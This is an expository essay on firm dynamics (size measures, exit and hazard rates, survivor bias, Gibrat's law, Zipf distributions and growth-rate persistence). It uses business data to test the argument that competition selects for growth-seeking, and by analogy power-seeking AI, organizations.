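# Firm Size, Growth and Survival: What the Evidence Says About Selection for Growth-Seeking Organizations

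## Firms, size, growth, exit and the prediction to be tested

Firm dynamics is the study of how businesses start, grow, shrink and disappear. Economists and sociologists have worked on it for decades, mostly with records that governments and banks keep for other purposes, such as payroll filings and account histories. Much of this work relates a firm's size, age and growth to its chance of surviving another year.

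If the firms most eager for growth do grow most, and growth keeps them in business, the economy should fill up with growth-seeking firms, meaning firms that pursue growth beyond the point that is best for their owners or their stated purpose. Hendrycks (2023) makes a similar argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicting that competition will spread AI agents that gain power because they will out-propagate more restrained ones. There is no long record yet of organizations in which AI systems make most of the decisions, but the record of ordinary firms can be used to test the reasoning.

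### Firms and establishments

An establishment is a single business location, such as a shop, plant or office. A firm consists of all the establishments under one ownership, from one to several thousand. The Census Bureau's *About this Program*, which documents the main public statistics on American firm dynamics from 1978 to 2023, defines a firm as all establishments under a parent company's operational control. The United States had about 9.3 million private establishments in March 2025, according to *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. Those less than a year old made up about 11% of the total but employed only 3% of private-sector workers.

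Confusing firms with establishments leads to wrong conclusions about growth. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) gives the example of a national retail chain, which expands mainly by opening new stores. In data on establishments alone, each new store looks like a small new business, although a large old firm opened and paid for it. When the chain closes a store, an establishment disappears but the firm continues to operate.

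Firm age also needs careful definition, because a merger or reorganization can create a new legal entity out of old parts. When a firm first appears, Haltiwanger and colleagues therefore give it the age of its oldest establishment, then add one year for every year after that.

### Measures of size

Size usually means the number of employees, because governments collect payroll data on nearly every employer. US statistics count employees in the pay period that includes March 12. Researchers in finance more often use sales, total assets or the market value of a firm's shares. *Measuring Firm Size in Empirical Corporate Finance* (Dang, Li and Yang, 2018) found that these measures capture different aspects of size, so they are not interchangeable. For example, a bank can have far more assets than a cleaning company with the same number of employees.

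Head count is a poor measure of growth for very young firms, because most start with no employees and hiring the first is a big step for the owner. *Too fast to live?* (Coad, Frankish and Storey, 2019) therefore tracks sales, using bank records of 6,578 new British ventures. Different measures of growth are only weakly correlated, as *New Venture Growth* notes, so a firm's sales can grow fast while its employment stays flat. The OECD and Eurostat define a high-growth firm as one that starts with at least ten employees and grows by more than 20% a year for three years, in either sales or employment.

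The measured relationship between size and growth also depends on when size is measured. Suppose a firm that usually has about 50 employees dips to 45 in the year when a researcher sorts firms by size. It goes into a smaller class, recovers, and looks like a small firm that grew. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes small firms in general seem to grow faster than they do. Many researchers therefore classify a firm by the average of its sizes at the start and end of the period. This is a compromise, because a firm that jumps from 20 to 200 employees is then put in a size class it was never in.

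### Measures of growth

A firm can grow by expanding its own operations, which is called organic growth, or by buying other firms. Suppose a chain with 200 employees buys a rival's stores, which employ 100, and then hires six more people. Its head count rises from 200 to 306, but only six jobs are new. Haltiwanger and colleagues isolate organic growth by adding up growth store by store. They count the purchased stores' 100 workers in both the starting and final figures, so the chain grows from 300 to 306. This is clearly the right method for studying where new jobs come from, but it leaves out acquisitions, which matter for studying whether managers seek growth because a manager can make a company bigger by buying other firms.

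Two formulas for the growth rate are common. Write E₀ for employment at the start and E₁ for employment at the end. The log difference is

ln(E₁) − ln(E₀).

It is close to the ordinary percentage change when growth is small, and unlike the percentage change it treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite. The other formula, named after the economists Davis, Haltiwanger and Schuh (DHS), divides the change by the average of the two sizes:

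(E₁ − E₀) / [½ × (E₀ + E₁)].

| Employment | Percentage change | Log difference | DHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 110 | +10% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 50 to 100 | +100% | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 100 to 50 | −50% | −0.693 | −0.667 |
| 0 to 20 (entry) | undefined | undefined | 2 |
| 20 to 0 (exit) | −100% | undefined | −2 |

The log difference is undefined for a firm that has just entered or exited, because zero has no logarithm, but the DHS rate is defined for any firm that existed at either date, because the average of its two sizes is above zero. An entrant's change in size is twice that average, so its rate is 2 whatever its size, and an exiting firm's rate is −2. Firms present at both dates have rates between these limits. A firm's DHS rate is also the mean of its establishments' rates, weighted by their average sizes. The drawback is that the DHS rate compresses extreme changes, so a firm that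 grows from 1 employee to 1,000 has a rate of 1.996, almost the same as an entrant's.

Including firms that failed can reverse the relationship a study finds between size and growth. *Scaling behavior in economics*, a study of company growth, describes earlier research on firms with several establishments. Among the surviving firms, larger ones grew more slowly. When the researchers included the failures, growth rose modestly with size, because larger firms failed less often.

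### Kinds of exit

A firm exits when it disappears from the data. It may have failed, meaning it could not meet its obligations or cover its costs. Its owner may have closed it by choice, perhaps to retire. Or another firm may have absorbed it. *Understanding firm exit* (Cefis, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 142 articles on the subject, with special attention to these routes.

Different exit routes can have opposite causes. *Turmoil over the crisis (2022)*, a study of firms between 2010 and 2014, found that higher productivity made involuntary exit less likely and a takeover more likely. Combining the two in one measure of exit will therefore understate how well productivity protects a firm from failure. Takeovers also complicate any theory of selection, because the acquired firm no longer exists as a unit but its staff, plant and habits may continue inside the buyer.

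Researchers define firm exit differently, so their exit rates are not directly comparable. Haltiwanger and colleagues record a firm's death only when all its establishments shut down, which excludes mergers. Coad and colleagues use both the closing of the firm's bank account and a much narrower definition, default on its debts. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, separate bankruptcy, closure, dissolution and merger in Japanese data.

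According to the Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, the American counts of closings also omit establishments that shut temporarily. A firm that opens and closes between one March and the next never appears in the data. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that leaving out such short-lived firms lowers new firms' share of total payroll only from 1.72% to 1.64%.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability that a firm exits in a period, given that it has survived until then. Because it is measured only among firms still operating when the period begins, it can differ from the share of the original group that exits. A hypothetical group of 100 firms illustrates the difference.

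| Year | Firms at start | Failed | Closed by choice | Merged | Hazard of exit | Hazard of failure | Firms at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 68 |
| 3 | 68 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.3% | 2.9% | 61 |

Seven firms exit in the third year. They are 7% of the original hundred, but the hazard rate is 10.3% because only 68 firms remained at the start of that year. Multiplying the yearly survival rates gives the share of firms left after three years, 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.897 = 0.61. Only 14 of the 39 exits are failures, so counting every exit as a failure overstates the number of failures almost threefold.

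Real figures look much like this. Of American private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 79.6% still operating after one year, 68.9% after two and 61.4% after three. The corresponding hazard rates are 20.4%, 13.4% and 10.9%, and the rate had fallen to 7.7% by the tenth year. About half of that group reached their fifth year, as did 51.6% of those that opened in March 2019. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports the 51.6% figure for "firms", but the Bureau's survival series follows establishments.

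### Survivor bias

Survivor bias is the error of studying only the firms that lasted long enough to enter the sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) shows that, among establishments that opened in March 1994, the survivors' average size rose from 9.1 workers in March 1995 to 22.7 in March 2017. But the group as a whole had lost 467,059 establishments and 1.8 million jobs since opening, about 44% of the jobs it began with. A sample of only the survivors would miss these losses and make the group appear to have flourished.

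Part of the rise in average size may come from small firms closing rather than from firms growing. If three shops employ 2, 4 and 12 people and the two smaller ones close, average size doubles from 6 to 12, though the third hired no one. The averages alone cannot separate the two effects.

The same sorting affects hazard rates. If half of all new firms are fragile, with a constant 35% chance of exit each year, and half are robust, with a constant 5% chance, the hazard rate for the whole group is 20% in the first year and about 17% in the second. The rate falls because more of the fragile firms have exited, even though each remaining firm's risk is unchanged.

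### The prediction in four steps

The argument that competition favors growth-seeking organizations has four steps:

1. Organizations differ lastingly in how hard they pursue growth.
2. Those that pursue it harder grow more.
3. Growth, or the size it brings, lowers the risk of exit.
4. The trait therefore becomes more common, or the organizations that have it come to control more of the economy.

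They follow the general conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The word "lastingly" refers to the second condition. If firms chase growth under one chief executive and drop it under the next, there is little lasting difference between them for selection to act on.

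One of the two outcomes in step 4 can occur without the other. Take 100 firms with 100 employees each, half of them growth-seeking. Suppose that over a year 8 of the 50 growth-seekers exit and the rest expand to 120 employees, while 4 of the other 50 exit and the rest expand to 104. Growth-seekers now make up 42 of 88 firms, or 47.7%, so the trait has become rarer. But they employ 5,040 of 9,824 workers, or 51.3%, so their share of employment has risen even though they were twice as likely to exit. Economic control depends on growth and survival together, so the prediction could still hold if step 3 failed.

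The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, puts this in general form:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W.

Here z is a firm's trait (1 for growth-seeking, 0 otherwise), w is the factor by which its employment changes (0 if it exits), W is the average of w, and Δz is any change in the firm's trait. The first term is selection. In the example it equals 0.0128/0.9824, or 0.013, which is the rise from 50% to 51.3%. The second term is the effect of firms changing their trait, which is zero in the example.

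A positive first term does not mean that the trait caused the success. *The Mathematics of Evolution (2022)* explains that in biology, the trait may cause fitness, fitness may cause the trait, or something else may cause both. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trait can shift without any direct reward or penalty. In the experiment, AI agents solved arithmetic problems, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. When the researchers charged agents for the length of their output but did not penalize mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because short answers were more often wrong. Growth-seeking could likewise spread or die out among firms because it accompanies some other trait that matters more.

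Large firms exit less often than small ones. Haltiwanger and colleagues found this in American data even after controlling for age. But this correlation establishes none of the four steps. Step 1 remains open because a firm may be large through luck, an early start or a good product, without anyone in it having wanted growth more than its rivals did. Step 2 remains open because firms that tried hard to grow may not have grown. Step 3 is causal, and the correlation has other explanations, because efficient firms may both grow large and last, and failing firms may shrink before they close. Step 4 requires that the other steps hold and that new firms without the trait don't enter fast enough to offset its gains.

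Statistical controls can help with step 3, but the wrong ones hide the effect. Coad and colleagues criticize researchers for holding firms' final size constant when testing whether early growth helps them survive. Growth works partly by making a firm bigger, so this control removes one of the ways it could help. They compare this to testing whether beer impairs driving among people with the same blood alcohol level. Leaving out a control can also mislead. Some firms grow very fast because they take large risks, such as relying on one big customer, and if many of them fail, the cause may be the risks rather than the growth.

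## Gibrat's law and how growth depends on size and age

Most industries have many small firms and a few very large ones. In *Les Inégalités économiques* (1931), Robert Gibrat argued that chance alone could produce this pattern. His hypothesis, which economists now call Gibrat's law, is that a firm's proportional growth rate does not depend on its size. A firm with 10 employees and a firm with 10,000 would be equally likely to grow by 5% next year.

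Gibrat's law is a useful benchmark for the prediction about growth-seeking firms because, under it, some firms become huge even though none has a lasting advantage or tries harder than the rest. Growth rates would rise with size if being large helped firms expand, and faster growth would persist from year to year if some firms were consistently more ambitious and their ambition helped them grow.

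### From random growth to unequal sizes

Write S(t) for a firm's size in year t and e(t) for its growth rate that year. Gibrat's model is

S(t) = S(t−1) × (1 + e(t)),

where e(t) is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for every firm and does not depend on earlier draws. Applying the rule year after year gives

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + e(1)) × (1 + e(2)) × … × (1 + e(t)).

Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

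ln S(t) = ln S(0) + ln(1 + e(1)) + ln(1 + e(2)) + … + ln(1 + e(t)).

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent draws is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each draw. If each logarithmic term has mean m and variance v, and all firms start at the same size, then log size after t periods is approximately normal with mean ln S(0) + mt and variance vt. Size itself is therefore approximately lognormal, a lopsided distribution with most firms small and a long tail of large ones.

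The variance vt rises every year, so firm sizes spread out over time. Suppose all the firms start with 100 employees, and yearly log growth has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 years, the standard deviation of log size is 0.2 × √25 = 1, and about two thirds of the firms have between 37 and 272 employees. After 100 years, the standard deviation is 2, and about two thirds have between 14 and 739.

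Firm sizes in real economies do not spread out in this way. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, fitted a lognormal curve to nearly all American firms with employees. Their estimate of the standard deviation of log size was 1.81 in 1982 and 1.80 in 2012. Growth shocks as large as those in the example would have raised it to about 2.1 over those thirty years. Something must limit the spread, and the obvious candidates are the exit of old firms and the entry of new ones, which Gibrat's equation leaves out.

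### Exit, entry and the power law

Adding exit or a minimum size to the model also changes the shape of the distribution it produces. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, counted American firms in size classes, each with an upper limit three times that of the class before.

| Employees | Firms in 1997 |
|---|---|
| 41 to 121 | 190,236 |
| 122 to 364 | 53,513 |
| 365 to 1,093 | 14,903 |
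| 1,094 to 3,280 | 4,909 |
| 3,281 to 9,841 | 1,657 |
| 9,842 to 29,524 | 610 |

Each time size triples, the number of firms falls to roughly a third. This constant ratio indicates a power law, in which the share of firms larger than s is k/s^ζ for constants k and ζ (zeta). Under a lognormal distribution, the drop would get steeper with each larger size class. In Axtell's data, ζ was almost exactly 1. Economists call the case where ζ equals 1 Zipf's law, and under it firms with more than 1,000 employees are ten times as common as firms with more than 10,000.

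Gabaix (2008) explains in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* that random growth produces a power law only if some friction stops firms from becoming ever smaller. This friction can be a minimum size, or a steady rate of exit with new firms replacing those that leave. Size here is measured relative to the average firm, to exclude growth of the whole economy.

A simple case shows how the friction works. Suppose that each year 1% of firms triple in size, 3% shrink to a third, and the rest stay the same. Average growth is zero, because 1% of firms gaining 200% offsets 3% losing two thirds. Suppose also that firms in the lowest size class cannot shrink any further. The number of firms in each class becomes stable once as many firms move up from it as move down into it from the class above. If one class has 900 firms, 9 move up each year, so the class above must have 300 firms for 9 to move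 down, and the class above that must have 100. Each class is three times the size of the one below and has a third as many firms, which is the pattern in Axtell's counts. Without the minimum size, firms would keep moving into smaller and smaller classes and the numbers would never stabilize.

The general derivation takes only a few lines. Let γ be the random factor by which a firm's relative size changes in a year, and let G(x) be the share of firms larger than x. A firm will be larger than x next year if it is now larger than x/γ, so a stable distribution must satisfy G(x) = E[G(x/γ)], where E denotes the average over all values of γ. Substituting G(x) = k/x^ζ and cancelling gives

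E[γ^ζ] = 1.

If relative size does not grow on average, E[γ] = 1, so ζ = 1 solves the equation. A minimum size makes the exponent slightly higher, because firms at the minimum can only grow, so the others must on average shrink slightly relative to the mean. Gabaix derives ζ = 1/(1 − minimum size/average size). With a minimum of 1 employee and an average of 20, ζ is about 1.05.

American firm sizes may not follow Zipf's law. Axtell fitted a straight line to the logarithms of grouped counts, a method that cannot easily distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Kondo and colleagues had data on each firm and used maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the observed sizes most probable. They found that a lognormal fitted better than a power law, even far into the upper tail, and that a distribution combining the two fitted better still. Their evidence is stronger, but Zipf's law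 is still a useful approximation for large firms.

Researchers can't tell from either shape why firms grow. Axtell and Guerrero's *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions* derives Zipf's law from a different model, in which workers move between firms and tend to move toward larger ones. Both this model, where size is an advantage, and Gibrat's, where it is irrelevant, can produce nearly the same distribution. Researchers therefore have to follow firms over time to find out whether large ones grow faster.

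### Three ways to test the law

Edwin Mansfield's 1962 study of American steel, petroleum and tire companies set out three versions of Gibrat's law that researchers still use. The first covers all firms and counts an exit as growth of −100%. The second covers only firms that survive to the end of the period. The third covers only firms at or above the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm in the industry can produce at the lowest average cost.

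A common test regresses the logarithm of final size on the logarithm of initial size:

ln S(t) = a + β ln S(t−1) + error.

Under Gibrat's law, β equals 1. If β is below 1, small firms grow faster than large ones, and if it is above 1, they grow more slowly. Mansfield also compared the distribution of growth rates across size classes. *Gibrat's Law*, a review of about 60 studies by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, reports that by this test the law failed in seven of Mansfield's ten samples when he included all firms and in four of ten when he kept only survivors.

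Testing only survivors makes small firms appear to grow faster than they do. Suppose that, among both small and large firms, a third gain 30% in business, a third stay level and a third lose 30%. The large firms that lose business shrink but survive, while the small ones close because they can no longer cover their fixed costs. Average growth is then 0% among the large firms and 15% among the surviving small firms. Counting each closure as −100% lowers the small firms' average to −23%. A study of survivors and a study of all firms would therefore both reject Gibrat's law, in opposite directions, even though the initial changes in business followed it exactly.

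The choice of sample also matters in practice. *Does Gibrat's Law Hold in the Case of Young, Small Firms?* (Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 1999) describes a study of about 1,250 small manufacturers around Modena, Italy. The law held in most cases when the sample included every firm, but among survivors alone, the smaller firms grew faster.

### American manufacturing in the 1980s

Later researchers tried to remove this bias with a selection model. They estimated how a firm's chance of survival depends on its size, then adjusted the growth estimates for the slow growers that were probably missing. The adjustment depends on assumptions about how the missing firms would have grown, which nobody can observe.

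Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, applied it to publicly traded manufacturers. She found a weak departure from Gibrat's law among the smaller companies and none among the larger ones, with or without the adjustment. Her 1,778 firms had all grown large enough to raise outside capital, as Lotti and colleagues point out, so even the small ones were large by ordinary standards.

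Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, studied all the firms in 100 manufacturing industries and added firm age to the analysis. Growth fell with size even after he adjusted for exit, though less steeply among larger firms. Santarelli and colleagues report that growth fell with size in 89% of the industries and with age in 76%. About a third of the younger firms and 15% of the older ones dissolved over the four years of the study, so a sample of survivors would have left out many firms. In a companion study of manufacturers between 1976 and 1982, *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth*, Evans (1987) again found that growth fell with size and age. The result held under several assumptions about the missing firms.

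Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989), in *The Growth and Failure of U. S. Manufacturing Plants*, dealt with exit more directly. They followed more than 200,000 plants that opened between 1967 and 1977 and measured failure and growth separately. Larger and older plants failed less often, and those that survived grew more slowly. A plant's expected growth combines the two:

expected growth = (1 − hazard rate) × survivors' growth rate − hazard rate.

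Once failures are counted, either small or large plants can have higher expected growth. Suppose surviving small plants grow 20% a year and surviving large ones 5%. With hazard rates of 10% for small plants and 4% for large ones, expected growth is 8% and 0.8% respectively. If the hazard rate for small plants is 20% instead, their expected growth is −4%, which is lower than that of large plants.

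Dunne and colleagues found that expected growth fell with size among plants owned by single-plant firms but rose with size among those owned by multi-plant firms. One plausible reason is that a multi-plant firm can close a small plant and move the work to a larger one, whereas a single-plant firm that closes its plant leaves the business.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can distort even a study that tracks every exit. Suppose 300 firms all have a normal size of 20 employees, and that size never changes. Each year a third of them happen to have 16 employees, a third 20 and a third 24, regardless of how many they had the year before.

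When the firms are sorted by starting size, the 100 firms with 16 employees average 20 a year later, a rise of 25%, while the 100 with 24 employees also average 20, a fall of about 17%. Sorting by final size produces the opposite error. Sorting by each firm's average size over the two years gives the right answer, because every rise from 16 to 20 has a matching fall from 20 to 16 in the same class.

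| Size when sorted | Growth, by starting size | Growth, by final size | Growth, by average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | +25% | −20% | 0% |
| Exactly 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 20 | −17% | +20% | 0% |

Averaging works perfectly here because all the changes are temporary. If they were all permanent, starting size would be the correct basis. The right method therefore depends on how long changes in size last. Hall found that most yearly changes in employment at listed manufacturers were permanent, so regression to the mean is probably a minor problem in her data. It is a serious problem among small firms in the whole economy. Haltiwanger and colleagues found that these firms' growth in one year tended to reverse in the next, much more than that of large firms.

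### Firm age and the missing size effect

Haltiwanger and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using more than 70 million yearly observations of American firms from 1992 to 2005. They calculated growth for each size class in several ways, weighting firms by employment and counting entry and exit as well as changes in continuing firms. When they classified firms by starting size, those with one to four employees grew about 15.2 percentage points a year faster than those with 500 or more. The advantage was 3.3 points for firms with five to nine employees and 1.7 points for those with 10 to 19. When they used average size instead, small firms still grew faster, but by much less.

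Among firms of the same age, small firms no longer had a systematic growth advantage. With firms grouped by starting size, the smallest class still grew fastest, but firms with 5 to 499 employees grew more slowly than the largest. With firms grouped by average size, growth rose with size up to 500 employees.

Age makes such a difference to the measured effect of size because young firms are mostly small. Suppose that young firms grow 10% a year whatever their size and old firms do not grow at all. If 80% of small firms are young but only 10% of large ones are, small firms will average 8% growth and large firms 1%, even though size has no effect on growth. Startups make the real distortion much bigger because all their jobs are new. In the study, they had about 3% of American employment but accounted for almost 20% of the jobs created.

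This seems to contradict Evans, who found that small firms grew faster even after controlling for age, but he was estimating the growth of surviving firms from their starting size. When Haltiwanger and colleagues looked only at continuing firms and sorted them by starting size, they also found that small firms grew faster, with or without controls for age. When they sorted the same firms by average size, larger firms grew faster. Part of what Evans found may therefore be regression to the mean, though his data came from a different period and covered only manufacturing.

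Age has a more consistent effect than size. Young firms are more likely to exit than older ones, but those that survive grow faster, a pattern that Haltiwanger and colleagues call "up or out". They found it in every broad sector they examined and among firms of similar size. The result depends, however, on measuring the age of the firm rather than of its establishments. When they controlled for establishment age instead, firms that started small again appeared to grow much faster, because many new, small establishments belong to old, large firms.

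These results give little sign that a growth-seeking firm, once large, will keep growing faster than its rivals, though its size may make it safer. Among continuing firms of the same age, growth rose only modestly with average size and fell with starting size. Large firms had a clearer advantage in survival. They exited less often, which explains much of their higher growth in the overall comparison by average size.

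More recent data point the same way. In *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth*, Nachtrieb (2026) used the Census Bureau's current Business Dynamics Statistics to show that jobs gained through expansion and jobs lost through contraction were each about 10% of employment a year across all sizes. Gibrat's law implies that the two rates should be equal and should not vary with size. The check is rough because it does not separate young firms from old, and the Census table Nachtrieb cites appears to sort by establishment size rather than firm size.

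### New firms and services

If growth depends on age more than on size, Gibrat's law should fail among new firms and hold better as they mature. Lotti and colleagues tested this by tracking the monthly employment of 1,570 Italian manufacturers for six years from their start in January 1987. In some industries, the smaller entrants grew faster at first, but later their growth was no different from that of larger entrants. The researchers suggest that many firms start too small to compete on cost and have to expand quickly to survive. But they also describe a study of 3,308 new Portuguese manufacturers in which the smaller firms kept growing faster throughout the study period.

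If this explanation is right, the law should hold better where small firms are not at a disadvantage. In *Gibrat's Law*, Audretsch, Klomp and colleagues looked for such a case in the Dutch hospitality trade between 1987 and 1991. A neighborhood café serves a tiny market and needs little equipment, so it can be fully efficient with a handful of staff and has no pressing need to grow.

Whether Gibrat's law held depended on the sample. Among all 1,170 firms, sales grew by an average of 12.2% over the four years, and the law held only for camping sites, one of the five kinds of business. Among survivors, sales grew by an average of 27.2%, and the law held for cafés, hotels and camping sites but not for restaurants and cafeterias. Among large survivors, it held for every kind of business except restaurants.

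Audretsch and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the surviving firms. To pass, growth must not depend on size, and one year's growth must not predict the next. The test did not reject the law in 11 of 15 cases, whereas most earlier studies of manufacturing had rejected it. Some of those passes may reflect small samples, in which a modest departure from the law is hard to detect. When the researchers pooled the whole hospitality sector, the test rejected the law in two of three years. Size still had no measurable effect on growth, but growth in one year helped predict growth in the next.

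Santarelli and colleagues conclude from their review that Gibrat's law is neither generally valid nor generally false, and that it holds mainly in some services and among the largest firms. Even for large manufacturers the law is doubtful, since Audretsch and colleagues found only three studies of them that accepted it outright. Among 9,051 newly founded small service businesses in Italy, including restaurants, cafés and hotels, the law failed in three of five trades. Because these firms were all new, they may have been growing toward a workable size, as the young Italian manufacturers did.

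## How uneven and how lasting growth is

Fast growth should persist if steps 1 and 2 of the prediction are right, but not if Gibrat's law holds. If fast growth is mostly temporary, either firms' ambition to grow does not last or it has little effect.

### The tent-shaped distribution of growth rates

Most firms barely change in size in a given year, while a few grow or shrink a great deal. Stanley and colleagues described this pattern in 1996, using the sales of publicly traded American manufacturers. They measured each firm's growth as a log difference and plotted the frequency of each growth rate on a logarithmic vertical axis. The plot formed a tent shape, with two nearly straight lines meeting at a peak, whereas a normal distribution would have formed a rounded arch.

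Statisticians call this shape the Laplace distribution. *Scaling behavior in economics*, a follow-up by the same team, gives the formula as

p(r) = [1/(√2 σ)] × exp(−√2 |r − m|/σ),

where r is the growth rate, m its mean and σ its standard deviation. The exponent contains the distance from the mean, |r − m|, whereas the normal curve's exponent contains the square of that distance. The normal curve therefore falls away much faster. Under the Laplace distribution, the chance that a firm's growth lands more than k standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is exp(−√2 k).

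| Distance from the mean | Normal curve | Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations | 1 in 22 | 1 in 17 |
| More than 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 70 |
| More than 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |
| More than 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 1,200 |

The Laplace distribution also has more firms close to the mean. About 51% are within half a standard deviation of it, compared with 38% under a normal curve.

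Real growth rates are more extreme than either a normal or a Laplace distribution predicts. Coad (2006), in *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation*, studied 10,000 French manufacturers. In 1997, the 100 fastest-growing firms all multiplied their sales by at least 2.16. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put about 9 firms above that level, and a Laplace distribution about 59. Among listed American companies, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, found that about one in a thousand yearly changes in sales was a rise or fall by a factor of more than 150. Changes that large are probably only possible for companies that start or end the year with almost no sales.

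The tent-shaped distribution of growth rates also appears within individual industries, so it is not just a by-product of mixing very different ones. In *Common Properties and Sectoral Specificities in the Dynamics of U.S. Manufacturing Companies* (2003), Bottazzi and Secchi found it in each of the 15 American manufacturing sectors they examined. In *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates* (2006), they studied about 8,000 Italian manufacturers in 55 sectors. They fitted a family of curves whose shape parameter equals 1 for a Laplace distribution and 2 for a normal one. The estimate differed significantly from 1 in only 15 sectors, and usually not by much. For all the sectors combined, it was 0.965.

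Bottazzi and Secchi also showed how such uneven growth can arise among firms that are identical, including in how much they seek growth. In their model, a sector has a limited number of business opportunities in each period, which are allocated at random. A firm that has already taken some opportunities is more likely to get the next, so a handful of firms end up with many while most get few. Each opportunity raises or lowers a firm's size by a random amount. When there are many firms and many opportunities, the distribution of firms' total changes in size approaches a Laplace distribution.

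Other mechanisms produce the same shape. Brigatti (2026), in *Growth-rate distributions at stationarity*, derives tent-like curves for animal populations that merely fluctuate around a stable level. The distribution of growth rates in a single year therefore cannot show why some firms grow so much. Growth in the years before and after is more informative. Coad points out that if success breeds success, as in Bottazzi and Secchi's model, fast growth should continue into the next year. If firms instead grow by adding large, indivisible assets such as a second factory, a year of fast growth should usually be followed by one of little growth.

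### Why growth varies less in large firms

Growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones, as one would expect if large firms are collections of smaller businesses. Suppose a firm consists of n equal parts whose growth rates are independent, each with standard deviation σ₀. The firm's growth rate is the average of these rates, so its standard deviation is σ₀/√n. By this square-root rule, a firm 100 times as large as another should have a tenth of the volatility.

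Growth volatility falls with firm size much more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. *Scaling behavior in economics* reports that the standard deviation of growth falls in proportion to size raised to the power −0.2, rather than −0.5, across companies with sales from under $1,000 to over $100 billion. Moran and colleagues found the same exponent in data on 24,233 American companies between 1961 and 2020. At that rate, a firm 100 times as large has about 40% of the volatility, rather than 10%. If growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points among firms with 10 employees, it will be about 16 points among firms with 1,000, rather than 4.

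One likely reason is that the parts of a firm are not independent. They share managers, a reputation and often customers, so they tend to do well or badly together. But a fixed correlation between them doesn't fit the data either. If every pair of parts had a correlation of 0.04, volatility would fall to about 20% of σ₀ and then level off. Real volatility keeps declining slowly over a very wide range of firm sizes. The second part of *Scaling behavior in economics* derives a slow, steady decline by modeling the firm as a hierarchy in which managers at each level follow decisions from above only some of the time.

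Another explanation is that a firm's parts are very unequal in size. A firm with 100 product lines of equal size has a tenth of the volatility of a single line. If one product brings in half the sales and the other 99 share the rest, the firm has half the volatility of a single line, because changes in its sales depend mostly on that product. Economists call models built on this idea granular.

Moran and colleagues tested two granular models and rejected both. If concentration on a few products or customers were the cause, some large firms should be far more volatile than others of their size, but the data contain too few such firms. The models also imply that growth rates should look normal once each is divided by the firm's typical volatility, at least for large firms. About 90% of the distribution did look normal after this adjustment, but extreme years were still too common, and no less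 so among large firms. The very largest companies were also more volatile than the −0.2 rule predicts. Moran and colleagues suspect that the parts of a firm become more closely linked as it grows, and found early evidence that the growth of larger firms follows that of the whole economy more closely.

These differences in volatility make it hard to tell which firms are ambitious from a list of fast growers. The standard deviations in the example above were 40 points for small firms and 16 for large ones. If growth in both groups follows a Laplace distribution with a mean of zero, about 12% of the small firms will grow by more than half in any year, compared with 1.4% of the large ones. The list of fast growers will consist mostly of small firms, and so will the list of the fastest shrinkers.

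### Whether fast growth repeats

Researchers usually measure persistence by autocorrelation, the correlation between a firm's growth in one period and its growth in the next. A value of 0.3 means roughly that a firm that grew 10 points faster than average in one period will grow 3 points faster than average in the next. Two early studies measured the growth of large American and British firms over periods of four to six years and found values of about 0.3. Coad's review of later work lists findings of positive, negative and zero autocorrelation in about equal numbers.

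Coad suspected that the studies disagreed because they covered firms of different sizes. He studied French manufacturers with about 20 employees or more, and excluded any that had merged or restructured so that he measured organic growth. Growth was negatively autocorrelated among the smaller firms, meaning a good year tended to precede a poor one, but positively autocorrelated among the larger firms. Small firms that had an extreme year, good or bad, were especially unlikely to repeat it. Coad (2008) and Werner Hölzl later found a similar pattern in Austrian services, where growth tended to reverse among growing micro firms and usually continued among larger ones.

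Indivisible investments would explain this. A bakery that opens a second shop doubles in size that year and probably doesn't grow the next. A chain with 200 shops can grow for five years under a single plan by opening ten a year. Positive autocorrelation in a large firm's growth may therefore reflect a long project rather than a lasting tendency to seek growth.

The average effect in France was small, and its size depended on the statistical method. Ordinary regression, which minimizes squared errors, gave an autocorrelation of −0.21 to −0.25 for yearly sales growth. Minimizing absolute errors gave about −0.05. Coad prefers the second method because squaring gives great weight to extreme years, which are common in a tent-shaped distribution and are the most likely to reverse. Over three years rather than one, the estimate for sales growth was slightly positive, at 0.013. All these figures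 exclude firms that closed between 1996 and 2002, so some of the worst reversals may be missing.

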